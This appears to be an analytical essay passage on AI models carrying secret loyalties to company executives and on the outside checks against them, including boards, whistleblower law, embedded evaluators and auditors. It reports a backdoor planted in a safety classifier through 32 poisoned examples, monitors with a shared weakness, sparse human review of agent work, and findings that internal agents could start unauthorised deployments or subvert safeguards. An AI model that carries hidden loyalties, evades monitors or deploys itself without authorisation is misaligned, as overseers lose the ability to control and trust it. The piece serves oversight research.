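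If xAI's explanation is correct, nobody proposed the behaviour, so a reviewer had no suspicious edit to reject. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* allows for such accidents, for example a badly designed reward that makes a model loyal to the chief executive during training. Users could also see Grok's searches, so the behaviour was poorly hidden. The case is therefore weak evidence that executives plant loyalties, but it shows that a released model can defer to its owner without anyone announcing it.

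An owner might reply that a company is entitled to decide how its product behaves. Newspapers have editorial lines and social media platforms have moderation policies, and few people call either sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne accept that the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations, and they fear that autonomous AI could remove it.

The position paper's test is whether the loyalty is disclosed. If a company publishes a rule that its model will favour the owner's views, customers can leave, journalists can criticise it and governments can respond. The paper says that these pressures can "possibly" deal with open loyalties, whereas a secret loyalty is designed to escape them. People can apply this test without agreeing on what a neutral answer would be. But disclosure is only a minimum requirement, because a published instruction to put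 security flaws into competitors' software would still be wrong.

A loyalty is hard to detect by questioning the model alone. Lamerton and Roger planted loyalties in models of three sizes and tried a range of auditing methods that did not look inside the model. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model served but remained low overall. An auditor who suspects a particular executive therefore has some advantage but would learn more from the training data, so auditors' access matters when judging the outside checks below.

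### Checks from outside the chain of command

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their companies. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. The table compares these arrangements with other checks on a company's leaders.

| Check | What it can see | Whom it can stop | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | The instructions the company chooses to publish | Nobody directly, though users can object or leave | The company |
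| Whistleblowers | Whatever their work exposes them to | Nobody directly, though regulators and courts may act | The employer, at some legal risk |
| Board of directors | What executives report and whatever else it demands | The chief executive | Those who appoint directors, or staff and investors in a revolt |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Nobody, but METR can publish its findings | Anthropic |
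| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreed parts of testing, training and monitoring | Nobody, but they can publish their findings | OpenAI, which can also decline to renew short pilots |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever their agreements allow | Nobody, unless an agreement or law gives them that power | The company that hires them |

In Grok's 2025 incidents, people could see the altered instructions in the published prompts only when the published version matched the one in use. Reading the prompts also can't help anyone detect a loyalty that the model acquired in training.

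Whistleblowers can report problems that don't appear in a model's prompt. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Reports go to the company's officers and directors, except those accused in the report, which matters when the accused is an executive. However, the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model that covertly promoted the politics of its developer's chief executive might not qualify.

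A board is the only check in the table that can dismiss a chief executive, but that power can be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors responsible lost their seats. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation now controls its for-profit company, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise decisions they helped to make.

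Directors may also know little about how staff use unreleased models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that by using its best systems internally, a company could accumulate power unnoticed. It recommends a dedicated board to supervise internal use, supported by a technical monitoring team. Such a board would see more than ordinary directors do, but it would add little independence if the chief executive chose its members.

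METR's staff have much closer access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

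Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. A month before Anthropic announced these terms, Gyges (2026) rejected a similar comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees.

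Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its examiner and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change. But the terms do make misconduct harder to conceal, because an executive would have to hide it from six more people, none of whom depends on Anthropic for promotion. Outsiders have also published unwelcome findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks.

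The public may still be unable to judge the evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway. Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI companies, so they have an interest in stronger access rights as well as direct experience of the problem.

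OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Both projects concern misbehaviour by models, so they might not cover an executive who misused a model.

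In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would discourage employees who want to report a superior. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

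*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but much less so for a finding about the company's leaders. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine.

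The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside scrutiny to more of the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed it in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, while minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The first auditors may therefore start before anyone has settled what they should check. The accord is voluntary, and a company that disliked its auditor could presumably hire a more lenient one.

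Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much money at stake has a reason to keep the relationship friendly. Paying evaluators from a common fund would help, as would requiring companies to tell a regulator when they end an evaluator's access and why.

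### When there are fewer colleagues to refuse

None of these outsiders can block a change as it happens, so a company still relies on employees who refuse to help. In the fraud survey described earlier, employees' tips exposed about 24% of cases. Suppose a plan to plant a secret loyalty needs ten engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one will is 65%. If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only two engineers, the chance falls to 19%.

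AI companies are moving in this direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the result. Monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work at Anthropic each week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the rate of flags that all records total 50 million to 100 million a week, so people review at most about one in a million.

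People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues note that these people are senior: chief executives, chief scientists, officers responsible for safety policy and members of safety committees. If automation keeps moving from less important decisions to more important ones, the last humans with real control will be the executives whom Banerjee and Aarne consider hardest to constrain. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned agents taking over research, but an executive with obedient agents would also benefit from the loss of human review.

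AI agents could take over some of the refusing. Anthropic argues for this in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic notes that people seizing power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse as those others might have. A well-trained agent might refuse more reliably than an engineer who fears losing their job.

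But agents that run on the same model share the weakness of the AI approvers described earlier. One change to the model or its instructions can affect them all, whereas an executive would have to persuade or replace ten engineers one at a time. The AI monitors have the same weakness. In a 2026 experiment, Bowers and colleagues needed only 32 poisoned training examples to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests. An agent's refusal is therefore a useful safeguard against an executive only if that executive can't change the agent alone.

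Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions that only people may make, and report any case in which an agent made one anyway. They also suggest planting flawed proposals to see how often the people in charge reject them. To help restrain executives, the list should include changes to the agents' training, their monitors and the approval rules. At least one of the required approvers should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, and that person needs enough time and technical help to understand what the agents have done.
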